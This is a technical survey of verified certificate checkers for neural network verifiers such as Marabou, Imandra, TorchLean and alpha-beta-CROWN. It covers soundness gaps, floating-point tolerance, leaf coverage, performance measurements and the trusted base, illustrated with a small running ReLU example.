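Yang and colleagues state that no fully verified proof checker exists for traditional neural network verifiers. They cite the 2023 position paper by Desmartin and colleagues, who had only begun their proof at that point. The statement was correct when the preprint appeared in July 2025, but it went out of date that September, when Desmartin and colleagues published their soundness theorem for the Imandra checker. The theorem leaves out the ReLU bound rules, so whether the checker counts as "fully" verified depends on how strictly the word is read.

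Isabelle/HOL does not appear to have a checker for certificates from Marabou or a similar verifier. Among the main conferences, neither CAV's 2026 *Accepted Papers* nor the 2026 *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, edited by Dutertre and Könighofer, lists one by title. The closest entry at CAV is a prover in Rocq for properties of neural networks. A workshop on logic and neural networks at FLOC (2026) included one Isabelle project, IsaGrad, but it concerns automatic differentiation, which computes gradients for training.

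Such a checker would be immediately useful with Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification* (2026) connects Vehicle to Isabelle/HOL, Rocq, Agda and Imandra. A person can then prove in one of these provers that a whole system, such as a medical device with a neural controller, stays safe, using a property of the network as one step. That step is only as reliable as the verifier's answer. Komendantskaya names integrating certified checkers into languages such as Vehicle as the next task after the Imandra result.

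For the leaf test, Isabelle already has a full proof of the Farkas lemma. A developer would still have to translate the tableau and bounds into Isabelle's form of linear constraints and prove the translation correct, which was the most laborious part in Imandra. If a leaf's vector fails, the checker could fall back on the verified simplex algorithm that Isabelle's proof of the lemma is based on, much as cvc5 served as a fallback for the 77 rejected leaves in 2022.

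The vectors could be simplified before checking. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes putting certificates into a standard form that an exact checker still accepts. For a contradiction, the easiest step is to multiply all coefficients by a common denominator, which changes (1/3, −1/2) to (2, −3). The leaf sum is multiplied by the same positive factor, so its sign stays the same.

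The soundness theorem in Imandra is about a query and contains no definition of a neural network. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) defines feedforward networks in Isabelle, in which values pass from the inputs through the layers without loops, and provides a tool that imports trained models from the TensorFlow.js library. *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems* (Stell, 2025) describes three representations: a directed graph of neurons, a list of layers and a sequence of matrices. Isabelle proofs show that they are equivalent, so a developer can use whichever suits a given proof. The matrices are the obvious choice for a tableau.

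Stell also verifies networks directly in Isabelle, without a certificate. One method is interval analysis, which passes ranges of values through the layers. On the running example, it gives only the bound y = 2f2 − f1 ≤ 2, which does not rule out the forbidden outputs y ≥ 3/2. A refinement divides the input region and repeats the calculation on each part. If we cut the range of x2 at 2/3, the lower part has f2 ≤ 2/3 and therefore y ≤ 4/3. The upper part has f1 ≥ 2/3, so y ≤ 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 as well. Both bounds are below 3/2, which proves the property.

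One cut is enough for this network, but the work grows steeply with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 20 inputs once produces over a million parts. With a certificate, an external program would do that search.

**The link between the two.** To join a checker to these networks, a developer could define a function in Isabelle that builds the query from a network N and a property P. The goal would be this theorem:

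```
if   the checker accepts a certificate for query(N, P)
then no input in the region of P makes N produce a forbidden output
```

Besides the soundness of the checker, this needs one new lemma, which states that every run of N that violates P gives a solution of query(N, P). In the running example, the proof would take any inputs x1 and x2 that produce a forbidden output, compute the other seven variables from them, and show that the five rows, the bounds and the two ReLU constraints hold. Stell's interval arithmetic would help with the hidden bounds, because there is already an Isabelle proof that its ranges contain every value the network can produce. Marabou would have to use the same order of rows and variables as the Isabelle function, or its vectors would refer to the wrong equations. A mismatch would cause the checker to reject certificates but could not make the theorem false.

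Isabelle can translate a checker's functions into Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) used this feature to generate a verified loss function and its derivative for training networks. The checker must use operations a computer can carry out, such as those on lists and rational numbers, though the theorem about the network can still refer to real numbers. The translation is unverified, but Lammich has shown with a checker for SAT proofs that verification in Isabelle can extend to LLVM code, which is close to machine code.

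## Checking bound-propagation certificates in Lean

Marabou closes each case by solving linear constraints, which also produces the contradiction vector. The fastest verifiers for large networks, such as α,β-CROWN, mostly avoid solving linear programs. Instead, they compute, layer by layer, linear functions of the input that bound each neuron's value from above and below. If the bounds on the output exclude every forbidden value, the answer is UNSAT. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. This method produces no contradiction vector, so the evidence is the list of bounds, and a checker has to confirm that each one is valid.

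*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean 4 library with checkers for such bounds. Lean 4 is both a theorem prover and a programming language.

### Linear bounds for one ReLU

Suppose that f = ReLU(z) and that z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, then f = z, and if u ≤ 0, then f = 0, so one line describes the ReLU exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable: its graph bends inside the interval, and the verifier encloses it between two lines, the upper of which is the edge of the convex hull that Gokavarapu uses:

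α·z ≤ f ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

For z in [−1, 2], the upper line is (2/3)(z + 1). Because the ReLU is convex, a checker can confirm this bound by testing only the two endpoints. The line gives 0 at z = −1 and 2 at z = 2, which match the ReLU's outputs. The line (z + 1)/2 would fail because it gives 3/2 at z = 2, where the ReLU gives 2.

For the lower line, the checker only has to confirm that α is between 0 and 1. If z is positive, α·z is at most z, and if z is negative, α·z is at most 0. A slope of 3/2 would fail, because the line would give 3 at z = 2.

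The upper line depends on the interval, so a wrong interval can make the line unsound even if it is computed correctly. If z could reach 3, the line would give 8/3 there, which is less than the true output of 3.

### A certificate for the running example

In the running example, both inputs lie in [0, 1] and the query forbids y in [3/2, 5]. A bound-propagation certificate could contain these entries:

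| Quantity | Interval | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | [0, 3] | 2x1 + x2 | 2x1 + x2 |
| z2 | [−1, 1] | x2 − x1 | x2 − x1 |
| f1 | [0, 3] | 2x1 + x2 | 2x1 + x2 |
| f2 | [0, 1] | 0 | (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 |
| y | [−3, 2] | −2x1 − x2 | 1 − 3x1 |

The first ReLU is always active, so f1 has the same bounds as z1. The second is unstable, so it needs the two lines. To bound y = 2f2 − f1 from above, the verifier uses the upper bound of f2, whose weight is positive, and the lower bound of f1, whose weight is negative. The result is 1 − 3x1, the same bound that the convex hull gave earlier, so the verifier again settles the query without a split. The interval for y still goes up to 2, as in Stell's interval analysis.

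The lower bound of f2 in the table uses α = 0. With α = 1 it would be x2 − x1, which is equally valid, but the lower bound of y would then drop from −3 to −4. The best slope depends on the output property being proved, so α-CROWN searches for good slopes. The checker can skip this search and test the resulting slopes.

TorchLean's certificate is a JSON file that covers every node of the network. According to *CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta*, the documentation of the checker for α,β-CROWN, the file contains the input node, the intervals, the linear bounds, the slopes α, and a phase for each ReLU. The phase is −1 for inactive, 0 for unstable and 1 for active.

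### One meaning for the network

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, such as linear layers and ReLUs, in which each node uses only the results of earlier nodes. Lean definitions give each operation a mathematical meaning, so the graph denotes a function from inputs to outputs. TorchLean's theorems are about this function, whereas the theorem in Imandra is about a query.

Users can write a model directly in TorchLean. George and colleagues proved that, for a restricted class of such programs, the translation into a graph preserves the results. For networks from the verification competition, an unverified Python script converts the network and property files. If it converts a layer incorrectly, the theorems apply to the wrong network.

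### Recomputing the bounds

The checker goes through the nodes in order. For each node, it reads the certificate's linear bounds for the inputs, applies the rule for the node's operation and compares the result with the certificate's entry. For y in the example, it would read the bounds of f1 and f2, compute 1 − 3x1 and compare that with the entry for y.

The checker also tests whether each ReLU's phase is consistent with its interval. The first ReLU can have phase 1 because its interval is [0, 3]. Phase 1 would fail for the second ReLU because its interval, [−1, 1], includes negative numbers. When a phase passes, the checker uses the exact line, f = z or f = 0.

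This checker takes the intervals from the certificate and compares only the linear bounds. TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* describes the intervals as trusted for the purposes of the theorem. For example, the input (0, 1) violates the query that forbids y in [1/2, 5], but a forger could hide this by writing the interval [−1, 0] for z2 and marking the second ReLU as inactive. The phase agrees with the interval, so f2 = 0 and y ≤ −2x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Every linear bound then matches the recomputation, even though the claim is false.

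Users of this checker therefore have to confirm the intervals separately, for example by running TorchLean's own interval propagation from the input region. But that check would also reject some valid certificates. If a verifier splits on the second ReLU, the interval [−1, 0] is correct in the inactive branch because the branch assumes it, even though it does not follow from the inputs. The certificate would have to record the split so that a checker could distinguish an interval assumed in a branch from an unjustified one.

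The same gap affects operations that the linear rules do not cover. For these, the checker takes constant bounds from the node's interval, according to TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)*. Average pooling is not on the list of supported operations, so if a verifier had the auto_LiRPA bug described earlier and wrote its wrong pooling bounds into the intervals, the checker would accept them. A developer could avoid this by expressing the pooling as a linear layer, for which the checker has a rule.

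### What is proved, tested and trusted

TorchLean has several checkers, and they differ in how much of the argument Lean confirms:

| Checker | Lean theorem | Executable test | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Over the real numbers, intervals that exactly follow the rules contain every value in the network | Recomputes the intervals in floating point | That rounding has not made an interval too narrow |
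| Linear bounds | Over the real numbers, bounds that follow sound rules enclose every value | Recomputes the bounds in floating point and compares them within a tolerance | The intervals, and the effect of rounding and the tolerance |
| Classification margin | If the output bounds are valid and the correct class stays ahead, the classification cannot change | Repeats the comparison between classes | The output bounds |
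| Branch-and-bound leaves | None about the network | Tests each leaf's box and compares its bound with a threshold | The bounds, and that the leaves cover the input region |

The interval theorem is in TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect*, where IBP stands for interval bound propagation. The proof uses a lemma for each operation, which shows that if the inputs lie in their intervals, so does the result. An induction over the nodes then extends this to the whole graph. The theorem covers linear layers, ReLUs, and some smooth functions that Marabou's certificates do not support. For tanh, the proof shows that the function always increases, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound its values in between.

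The theorem for linear bounds is more general. In TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)*, it assumes the rules are sound, so different certificate formats can share it, but anyone who applies it has to prove that the rules they use are sound. TorchLean's guide, *Verification*, names separate theorems that prove this for the α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN rules.

The margin checker does the least of the three checkers that concern a network's outputs. If a file lists a lower bound of 1.2 for the correct class and an upper bound of 0.7 for its only rival, the checker confirms that the margin is at least 0.5 without recomputing either bound.

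### What agreement within a tolerance proves

TorchLean recomputes the bounds in a linear-bound certificate and accepts the certificate if its results match the stated bounds up to a small floating-point tolerance. Acceptance shows that two programs got nearly the same numbers. Because TorchLean applies its own rules, this is good evidence against many programming errors in the verifier, but it doesn't prove that the bounds hold.

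Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶ and the running example forbids y in [1, 5]. The input (0, 1) gives y = 1, so the correct answer is SAT. A certificate could lower the upper bound of f2 by 10⁻⁶, to (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 − 10⁻⁶, and still pass at that node. The checker uses this stated bound at the next node, so it computes y ≤ 1 − 3x1 − 2·10⁻⁶. The output appears to stay below 1, so the checker accepts the false UNSAT claim. Each node can add another error of this size, and later weights multiply the earlier errors. A weight of 1,000 would turn an error of 10⁻⁶ into 10⁻³.

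If the margin is large compared with these errors, the conclusion is very probably right, but the checker doesn't calculate how large the errors could be.

The theorems do not close this gap, because they are about real numbers and the interval theorem requires every entry to equal the computed one exactly. Lean also cannot turn the test into a theorem, because its kernel, the small program that checks every proof, cannot calculate with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which are implemented by code outside the logic. The project's README, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, also distinguishes an accepted certificate from a guarantee. A guarantee also requires the soundness theorem and its hypotheses, and a Lean proof requires kernel-checked evidence that the certificate was accepted.

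For ReLU networks, the most direct remedy is exact arithmetic. The stored weights are floating-point numbers, which are all fractions, and the rules use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a checker could recompute all the bounds as fractions. It should also accept a bound that is looser than the recomputed one and reject any that is tighter. George and colleagues describe such a one-sided test for intervals in an appendix. The interval theorem currently requires equality, so it would need a small extension to cover this test. The induction would work as before because any value in the recomputed interval also lies in any wider one.

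The checker would be faster with directed rounding, which rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down so that rounding can only loosen the bounds. George and colleagues modeled 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean and proved that interval operations in it enclose the exact results. But TorchLean's documentation states that a complete theorem for linear bounds in this arithmetic still needs a separate proof.

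LeanCert, another Lean project, already uses this approach for other kinds of numerical claims. Its checkers compute with fractions or similar exact numbers, and a soundness theorem turns a successful check into a theorem about the real numbers.

### Do the leaves cover the input region?

When the bounds for the whole input region are too loose, α,β-CROWN divides the problem and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. The tool can write a file with one entry for each final part, or leaf. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean then checks that each leaf is a box inside the stated root box and that at least one of its lower bounds exceeds the corresponding threshold. The file does not include the network, so the checker cannot recompute the bounds.

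The documentation also doesn't list a check that the leaves cover the root box. The appendix by George and colleagues includes coverage among the checks for branch-and-bound certificates, but the published leaf checker does not appear to implement it. Its exporter derives the root box from the leaves by taking the smallest and largest value of each input.

The running example shows why this matters. Suppose the query forbids y in [1/2, 5] and the file has only two leaves:

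| Leaf | x1 | x2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1/4, 1] | [0, 1] | 1/7 |
| 2 | [0, 1/4] | [0, 1/4] | 1/4 |

Both bounds are correct, and linear bound propagation can derive them. Both are below 1/2, so both leaves pass. The smallest and largest values give x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], so the derived root box is the full input region. But the leaves leave out the part with x1 < 1/4 and x2 > 1/4, which contains the violation (0, 1).

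Checking the leaves therefore does not verify the search, even if we trust every bound, because the leaves may not cover every input. Marabou's proof trees avoid this problem by recording the splits instead of only the final boxes. If α,β-CROWN exported its splits as a tree, a Lean checker could compute the boxes itself, and a covering lemma like the one in Imandra would guarantee that they cover every input. Each leaf would also need its own linear-bound certificate.

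### Experiments

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 queries from a competition benchmark of fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared bounds computed in Lean with bounds from an external α-CROWN program:

| Where the bounds were computed | Method | Proved, of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds for the property | 6 | 22.60 s |
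| Lean | Linear bounds with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External, processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External, graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

Lean ran faster with imported optimised slopes but proved no more properties. The external program proved seven more, which George and colleagues do not count as TorchLean claims unless Lean has replayed the certificates. The Lean runs used ordinary double-precision arithmetic, so the limits of floating-point checking apply to them too, although George and colleagues call these results verified.

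The second experiment checked certificates for a much smaller model, a linear classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed that 318 kept their label when each input changed by up to 0.02. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and 0.057 at most. The model has no ReLUs, so this experiment did not measure how long it takes to check the two lines for unstable neurons.

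A third experiment suggests how much precisely defined arithmetic can slow a computation. One stage of a search for a stable controller, with networks of width 100, took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's 32-bit model, roughly 80,000 times as long. A certificate checker that used the same arithmetic for every operation could also be slow, although this experiment didn't time one.

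### From linear bounds to exact multipliers

A verifier could also translate its linear bounds into Gokavarapu's entailment certificates. In the running example, the certificate for y ≤ 1 uses the equations that define z1, z2 and y, plus only three inequalities: the upper line of the second ReLU with multiplier 2, z1 ≤ f1 with multiplier 1, and x1 ≥ 0 with multiplier 3. The upper line depends on the interval for z2, which needs two more short certificates.

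Andrew Yates's verifier NY uses this approach, according to its README, alabsystems' *ny*. For fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it recomputes the linear bounds as fractions and writes out the multipliers and inequalities, which a separate program, Clean, replays in a proof kernel. The README mentions Lean proofs of lemmas about the certificates but states no theorem that an accepted certificate implies the property of the network. It also reports that a Lean proof checker confirmed 50 UNSAT answers, but those checks used proofs from a SAT solver, not linear bounds. NY's certificate format is promising, but without a published soundness theorem, its checker does not yet have the standing of the one in Imandra.

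## How fast verified checkers run on real proofs

Desmartin and colleagues (2025) ran the main speed test of a verified checker for ReLU networks, using two sets of queries. One set concerns a collision avoidance network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and the other concerns a controller for robot navigation. Marabou solved every query, but it wrote no certificate when it could settle an UNSAT query during preprocessing. Desmartin and colleagues then ran both checkers on every certificate smaller than 5 MB.

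| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates checked, all accepted | 276 | 180 |
| Mean verification time (Marabou) | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Mean time of the native checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Mean time of the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |
| Imandra time ÷ verification time | 4.6 | 4.8 |
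| Imandra time ÷ native checking time | about 8,000 | about 900 |

The paper's headline figure, a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, is the first of the two ratios. It is useful to a Marabou user who wants to know how much longer a certified answer takes. That user waits for both Marabou and the checker, so the total is 5.6 to 5.8 times the verification time. The second ratio compares two programs that do the same job, so it is more useful to a developer who wants to make the checker faster. It is only approximate, because the paper gives the native times to one significant digit.

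Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's verification time, regardless of the network's size, but say this needs further investigation. Their averages cannot settle the question, because the two mean verification times are almost equal and two similar checking times would therefore look proportional whatever the cause.

### Limits of the test

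The certificates contained only case splits and contradiction vectors, because the ReLU bound rules were turned off. Turning them off probably slowed Marabou itself too. In the experiments for *Proof Minimization*, which used the rules, Isac and colleagues measured a mean verification time of 0.55 seconds on the robot navigation benchmark, about a tenth of the time in the table. The two figures are not directly comparable, since most queries in the later experiment were SAT, but the ratio of 4.8 could be considerably higher if Marabou ran at full speed.

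The 5 MB limit removed the 50 largest of the 506 certificates, and speed matters most for large certificates.

The networks are also small. Isac and colleagues tested every benchmark from the verification competition on which the certificate-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well. One of these benchmarks, Cersyve, is a 2025 set of networks for control systems with 65 to 198 ReLUs each, similar in size to the collision avoidance network. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, and an image classifier from the Cora benchmark has 1,750. The competition also includes much larger models, such as vision transformers, which the certificate-producing version of Marabou cannot handle.

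On the Cora network, even the native checker took 1,633 seconds per certificate on average, longer than Marabou's mean verification time of 1,278 seconds. If a verified checker were 900 times slower than the native one, it would take 17 days per certificate. This is a crude extrapolation, and the published Imandra checker would probably reject most of these certificates anyway because they use bound rules. But it shows that the short native checking times in the table don't reliably predict times for larger networks.

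### A rough count for one leaf

Desmartin and colleagues believe that the Imandra checker is slow mainly because it uses exact arithmetic and lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to compute with. They left a detailed analysis for future work. Counting the multiplications at one leaf gives an idea of how much the lists could matter.

The robot controller has 9 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and 3 outputs. Each ReLU needs three variables, so the query has 9 + 3·32 + 3 = 108 variables, ignoring biases. The tableau has 67 rows, one for each of the 35 weighted sums and 32 auxiliary variables. Only 579 of its 67·108 = 7,236 entries are nonzero, because each row involves only one neuron and its direct inputs.

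| How the checker computes the leaf sum | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Uses only the nonzero tableau entries | 579 + 108 = 687 |
| Uses every tableau entry | 7,236 + 108 = 7,344 |
| Scales every polynomial in full | 283 × 109 = 30,847 |

The last line follows the definitions in the Imandra proof, which turn this query into 67 equations and 216 inequalities, each a list of 109 numbers. The list for a bound has at most two nonzero numbers, but scaling it means multiplying all 109. The list-based method therefore needs about 45 times as many multiplications as one that skips zeros.

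The difference grows with the size of the network. For the Cora classifier, which has 784 input pixels, the same count gives 94 million multiplications per leaf with full polynomials and about 0.6 million with nonzero entries only. This might also explain why Imandra compares so much worse with the native checker on the collision avoidance network than on the robot controller. With full polynomials, the collision avoidance network needs roughly 15 times as many multiplications per leaf as the robot controller, but the native checker's work would grow more slowly if it skips zeros.

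Exact arithmetic makes each of these operations slower. A processor can multiply two floating-point numbers with a single instruction, but adding two fractions requires finding a common denominator and usually reducing the result to lowest terms. The size of the fractions at a leaf is limited, though, because the checker never divides. Each term of the leaf sum is the product of an entry of the contradiction vector, a tableau entry and a bound. If each of these has at most 17 decimal places, every denominator divides 10⁵¹, which takes about 170 bits, or three machine words.

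A developer could therefore avoid fractions by multiplying all the numbers by a suitable power of ten and computing with large integers. This scaling would not change the sign of the leaf sum.

### What the 2023 measurements show

Only one published experiment compares data structures in the Imandra checker. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues compiled an earlier version from OCaml code generated by Imandra and timed it on five ACAS Xu proofs. They stored vectors either as lists or as sparse maps, which hold only the nonzero entries. They tested each data structure in a full mode, which checks the bound steps, and a partial mode, which applies the bounds stated in those steps without checking them.

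| Network and property | C++, full | Lists, partial | Lists, full | Sparse, partial | Sparse, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), property 3 | 5.1 s | 167 s | 878 s | 15 s | 4,785 s |
| N(2,9), property 4 | 5.7 s | 207 s | 1,020 s | 11 s | 8,818 s |
| N(3,7), property 3 | 10.6 s | 300 s | 1,494 s | 25 s | 1,639 s |
| N(5,7), property 3 | 2.6 s | 58 s | 311 s | 50 s | 12,276 s |
| N(5,9), property 3 | 15.1 s | 425 s | 2,210 s | 31 s | 6,265 s |

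In partial mode, sparse maps were faster on all five proofs, by a factor of 1.2 to 18. In full mode they were slower on all five, by a factor of up to 39. The last sentence of the paper's appendix wrongly states the reverse. Desmartin and colleagues concluded that one configuration contained inefficient code, and the table suggests it was the sparse version of the bound-step check. With lists, the bound steps took about 80% of the time, so a developer who adds them to the verified checker should expect them to take up most of its running time.

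Using partial mode to gain speed is unsafe because the checker would use any bound in the certificate, even a false one. The paper's finding that the fastest mode takes about twice as long as C++ also compares a partial check with a full one.

In the table, the sparse version in partial mode took two to three times as long as the full C++ check on four of the five proofs. If the C++ checker also spent 80% of its time on bound steps, the sparse version would be 10 to 15 times slower on the same work. That factor includes the effects of both exact arithmetic and OCaml, yet it is far below the 900 to 8,000 of the 2025 test. Lists and full polynomials are therefore more likely to have caused most of the slowdown in that test. However, this is an inference from two different versions of the checker. Nobody has published a run of the same verified code with exact and floating-point numbers, which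 would directly measure how much exact arithmetic slows the checker.

The 2025 paper cites *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya, 2022) to support its claim that maps could make the checker much faster. The 2022 paper compared ways of representing matrices. When a network's weights were stored as lists, Imandra's inductive proof search did not terminate on properties of ACAS Xu networks. With functions backed by maps, Imandra proved some of these properties for simplified networks. These results show that the representation matters for finding proofs, but they are weak evidence of how fast a checker runs.

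### Refining a slow program into a fast one

A developer can prove soundness for a checker that uses lists, which make the proof easier, and then prove that a faster version using sparse arrays always returns the same result. This method is called refinement, and it can be done in steps. For the leaf test, the first step could replace the polynomials with the direct formula for the leaf sum, and the next could skip the zeros.

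*Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* (Lammich, 2024) presents a checker for SAT solvers' proofs that is verified down to LLVM code. The first version works with mathematical sets of clauses and has a short soundness proof. Later versions replace literals with 32-bit integers, clauses with arrays, and the set of known literals with an array of bits. At each stage, Lammich proved that the new operations match the old ones. For example, the code negates a literal by flipping the last bit of its integer.

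Lammich tested the checker on 151 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT competition. It ran alongside the solver CaDiCaL and read the proof as CaDiCaL produced it. The checker confirmed all 151 answers and added about 6% to the computing time. The user waited 10% longer than when the solver ran without producing a proof. The checker's peak memory use was 80% of the solver's, on top of the solver's own.

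On proofs stored in files, Lammich's verified checker was slightly faster than lrat-trim, a highly optimised checker without a correctness proof. The verified checker cake_lpr took about 17 times as long as Lammich's in total on the proofs it could handle. A verified checker written for the prover ACL2 took about 105 times as long as Lammich's on the 57 problems it had completed when Lammich stopped the test. All three verified checkers check the same kind of proof, so the large differences in speed show that verification by itself doesn't make a checker slow.

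Lammich spent roughly 40 hours on unverified C++ prototypes to find out which optimisations mattered, then roughly 200 hours on the verified version. Prototyping first is worth copying because it avoids verifying optimisations that turn out to make no difference.

A Marabou checker might not reach the same speed, because its leaf tests need larger numbers than the bits and fixed-size integers used in SAT proofs. The developer would have to verify a library for large-number arithmetic or trust an existing one. Refinement would remove the time spent handling lists and multiplying by zero, but some of the slowdown from exact arithmetic would remain.

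### Shorter certificates

Marabou records every bound it derives with a ReLU rule, including many that it never uses. In *Proof Minimization*, Isac and colleagues remove the unused ones while Marabou is still searching. Each time Marabou closes a leaf, their algorithm looks at the variables with nonzero coefficients in the combined expression. It keeps each bound step that supplied a bound in the leaf sum and repeats the analysis on that step's own vector. It can delete the remaining steps once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where they apply.

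A second algorithm uses the margin by which a leaf sum is negative to remove unnecessary bound steps. In the running example with x2 in [0, 1/4], a bound step lowers the upper bound of f2 from 1 to 1/4. If the query forbids y in [3, 5], row 3 gives a leaf sum of 2·(1/4) − 3 = −5/2. Without the step, the sum would be 2·1 − 3 = −1, which is still negative, so the certificate doesn't need the step. With the original range of [3/2, 5], the step has to stay because the root does not close without it. When several steps contribute to a leaf, the algorithm removes those with the smallest effect first, until it has used up the margin.

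The table shows averages for both algorithms together:

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Vectors per proof | Native checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 s | +11% |
| Cersyve | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s | +7% |
| Cora | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | +24% |
| MaxLeaky | 64, plus 48 other units | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 s | −2% |
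| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s | +5% |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | +2% |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and the native checker took 29% to 88% less time. The smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. On ACAS Xu, UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 104, and runs that exhausted the 16 GB of memory fell from 57 to 11.

These savings do not apply to the published Imandra checker. The method removes only bound steps and keeps every leaf, so it has nothing to remove from the certificates in the 2025 test. Isac and colleagues plan to extend the Imandra checker to bound steps and then measure the effect.

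Using up the margin also means the leaf can tolerate only smaller errors in its vector. In the printed algorithm, the test for removing a step allows the whole margin to be used, which would leave a sum of exactly 0 and make the leaf fail. A developer who combines the two should make the test strict and keep a small reserve for rounding errors.

### Checking leaves in parallel

SAT proofs are difficult to check in parallel because a step can depend on any earlier clause. *Checking Unsatisfiability Proofs in Parallel* (Manthey and Philipp, 2019) reports that checking a large proof takes about as long as solving the formula, but that other researchers had considered the standard checking method hard to parallelise.

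A leaf in a Marabou tree depends only on the query and on the splits and bound steps above it, so different processors could check the inactive and active leaves in the running example at the same time. For a larger tree, a program could follow the first three levels of splits and send each of the resulting subtrees, at most eight, to a separate processor. The soundness theorem applies to each subtree because it holds for all bounds. The user would have to trust the program that distributes the work, unless it too were proved to pass on the right bounds and wait for every result.

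The speedup from checking subtrees in parallel depends on the shape of the tree. If one of eight subtrees contains half of the leaves, the check can be at most about twice as fast. No one has published timings for a parallel version of the Imandra checker. Users with many certificates can more simply check different certificates at the same time.

Newer certificate formats may change how fast verified checkers run. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a parallel verifier based on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Several existing checkers can read Alethe, so developers could use ones that others have already optimised. But Picid also learns clauses from contradictions, and a clause learned in one branch may be useful in another, so its proofs may be harder to split into independent parts than tree-shaped proofs. *Generating and Checking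 DNN Verification Proofs* proposes a tree format that different verifiers can share, with a checking algorithm that is designed for speed and proven correct. Its abstract reports that the checker significantly outperforms earlier work on a benchmark of 16 networks. A fair comparison with Imandra's checker requires knowing whether the correctness proof covers only the algorithm or also the program that runs.

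### What to record in a benchmark

A mean time per certificate is hard to interpret without some information about the certificates. Five further measurements would make results easier to compare:

- **Certificate size.** File size in megabytes depends partly on how many digits the verifier prints, so a benchmark should also give the number of vectors. If there is a size limit, it should state how many certificates were above it.
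- **Number of leaves.** Leaves and bound steps need separate counts, along with the dimensions of the tableau. The averages from the minimisation experiments work out at about 13 microseconds per vector for the robot controller, 0.2 milliseconds for ACAS Xu and 33 milliseconds for Cora, so the number of vectors alone predicts very little.
- **Size of the rationals.** The largest numerator and denominator, in bits, would show whether exact arithmetic is becoming expensive. The leaf sum closest to zero is also worth recording, because it shows whether the test included any cases where rounding could change the verdict.
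- **Parsing time.** The 2025 evaluation gives a single checking time for Imandra, so readers can't tell how much of it went into reading the file. Lammich found that decoding the compressed proof format was one of the most expensive parts of an otherwise fast checker.
- **Rejections.** Each failure needs a reason, such as a leaf sum that is not negative, an unsupported step, a timeout or a lack of memory. In Lammich's test, cake_lpr failed on 13 of the 151 problems: six times because it ran out of memory, six times because it could not parse the input, and once because it ran out of time. None of these failures means that a proof was wrong, and an average over the accepted proofs would hide all of them.

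## What must still be trusted, and how small it can be made

The soundness theorem guarantees only that an accepted query has no solution. To conclude that the running network is safe, a user must also trust two input files, several programs that convert data, a theorem prover, a compiler, and the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. An auditor can follow the data through these in order, examining what an error at each point would do and what would rule it out.

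### The property and network files

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained models, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the query language of the field's annual competition. Whoever writes the property has to negate it by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, and this invites mistakes. Suppose the running example should only produce outputs between −2 and 1/2. A violation is then an output below −2 or above 1/2. If someone writes "and" instead of "or", the output has to be both, so the correct answer is UNSAT for every network, even though the input (0, 1) violates the property in the running example by giving y = 1.

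Units cause similar errors, since programs usually scale measurements before passing them to a network. Komendantskaya therefore splits a system's safety proof into three lemmas: one about the network and its scaled numbers, one that translates the result into real-world quantities, and one that derives the safety of the whole system. A certificate supports only the first. For example, if x2 is a distance of up to 100 metres divided by 100, a rule for distances below 20 metres must cover x2 from 0 to 0.2, and a file that stops at 0.02 omits nine tenths of that range.

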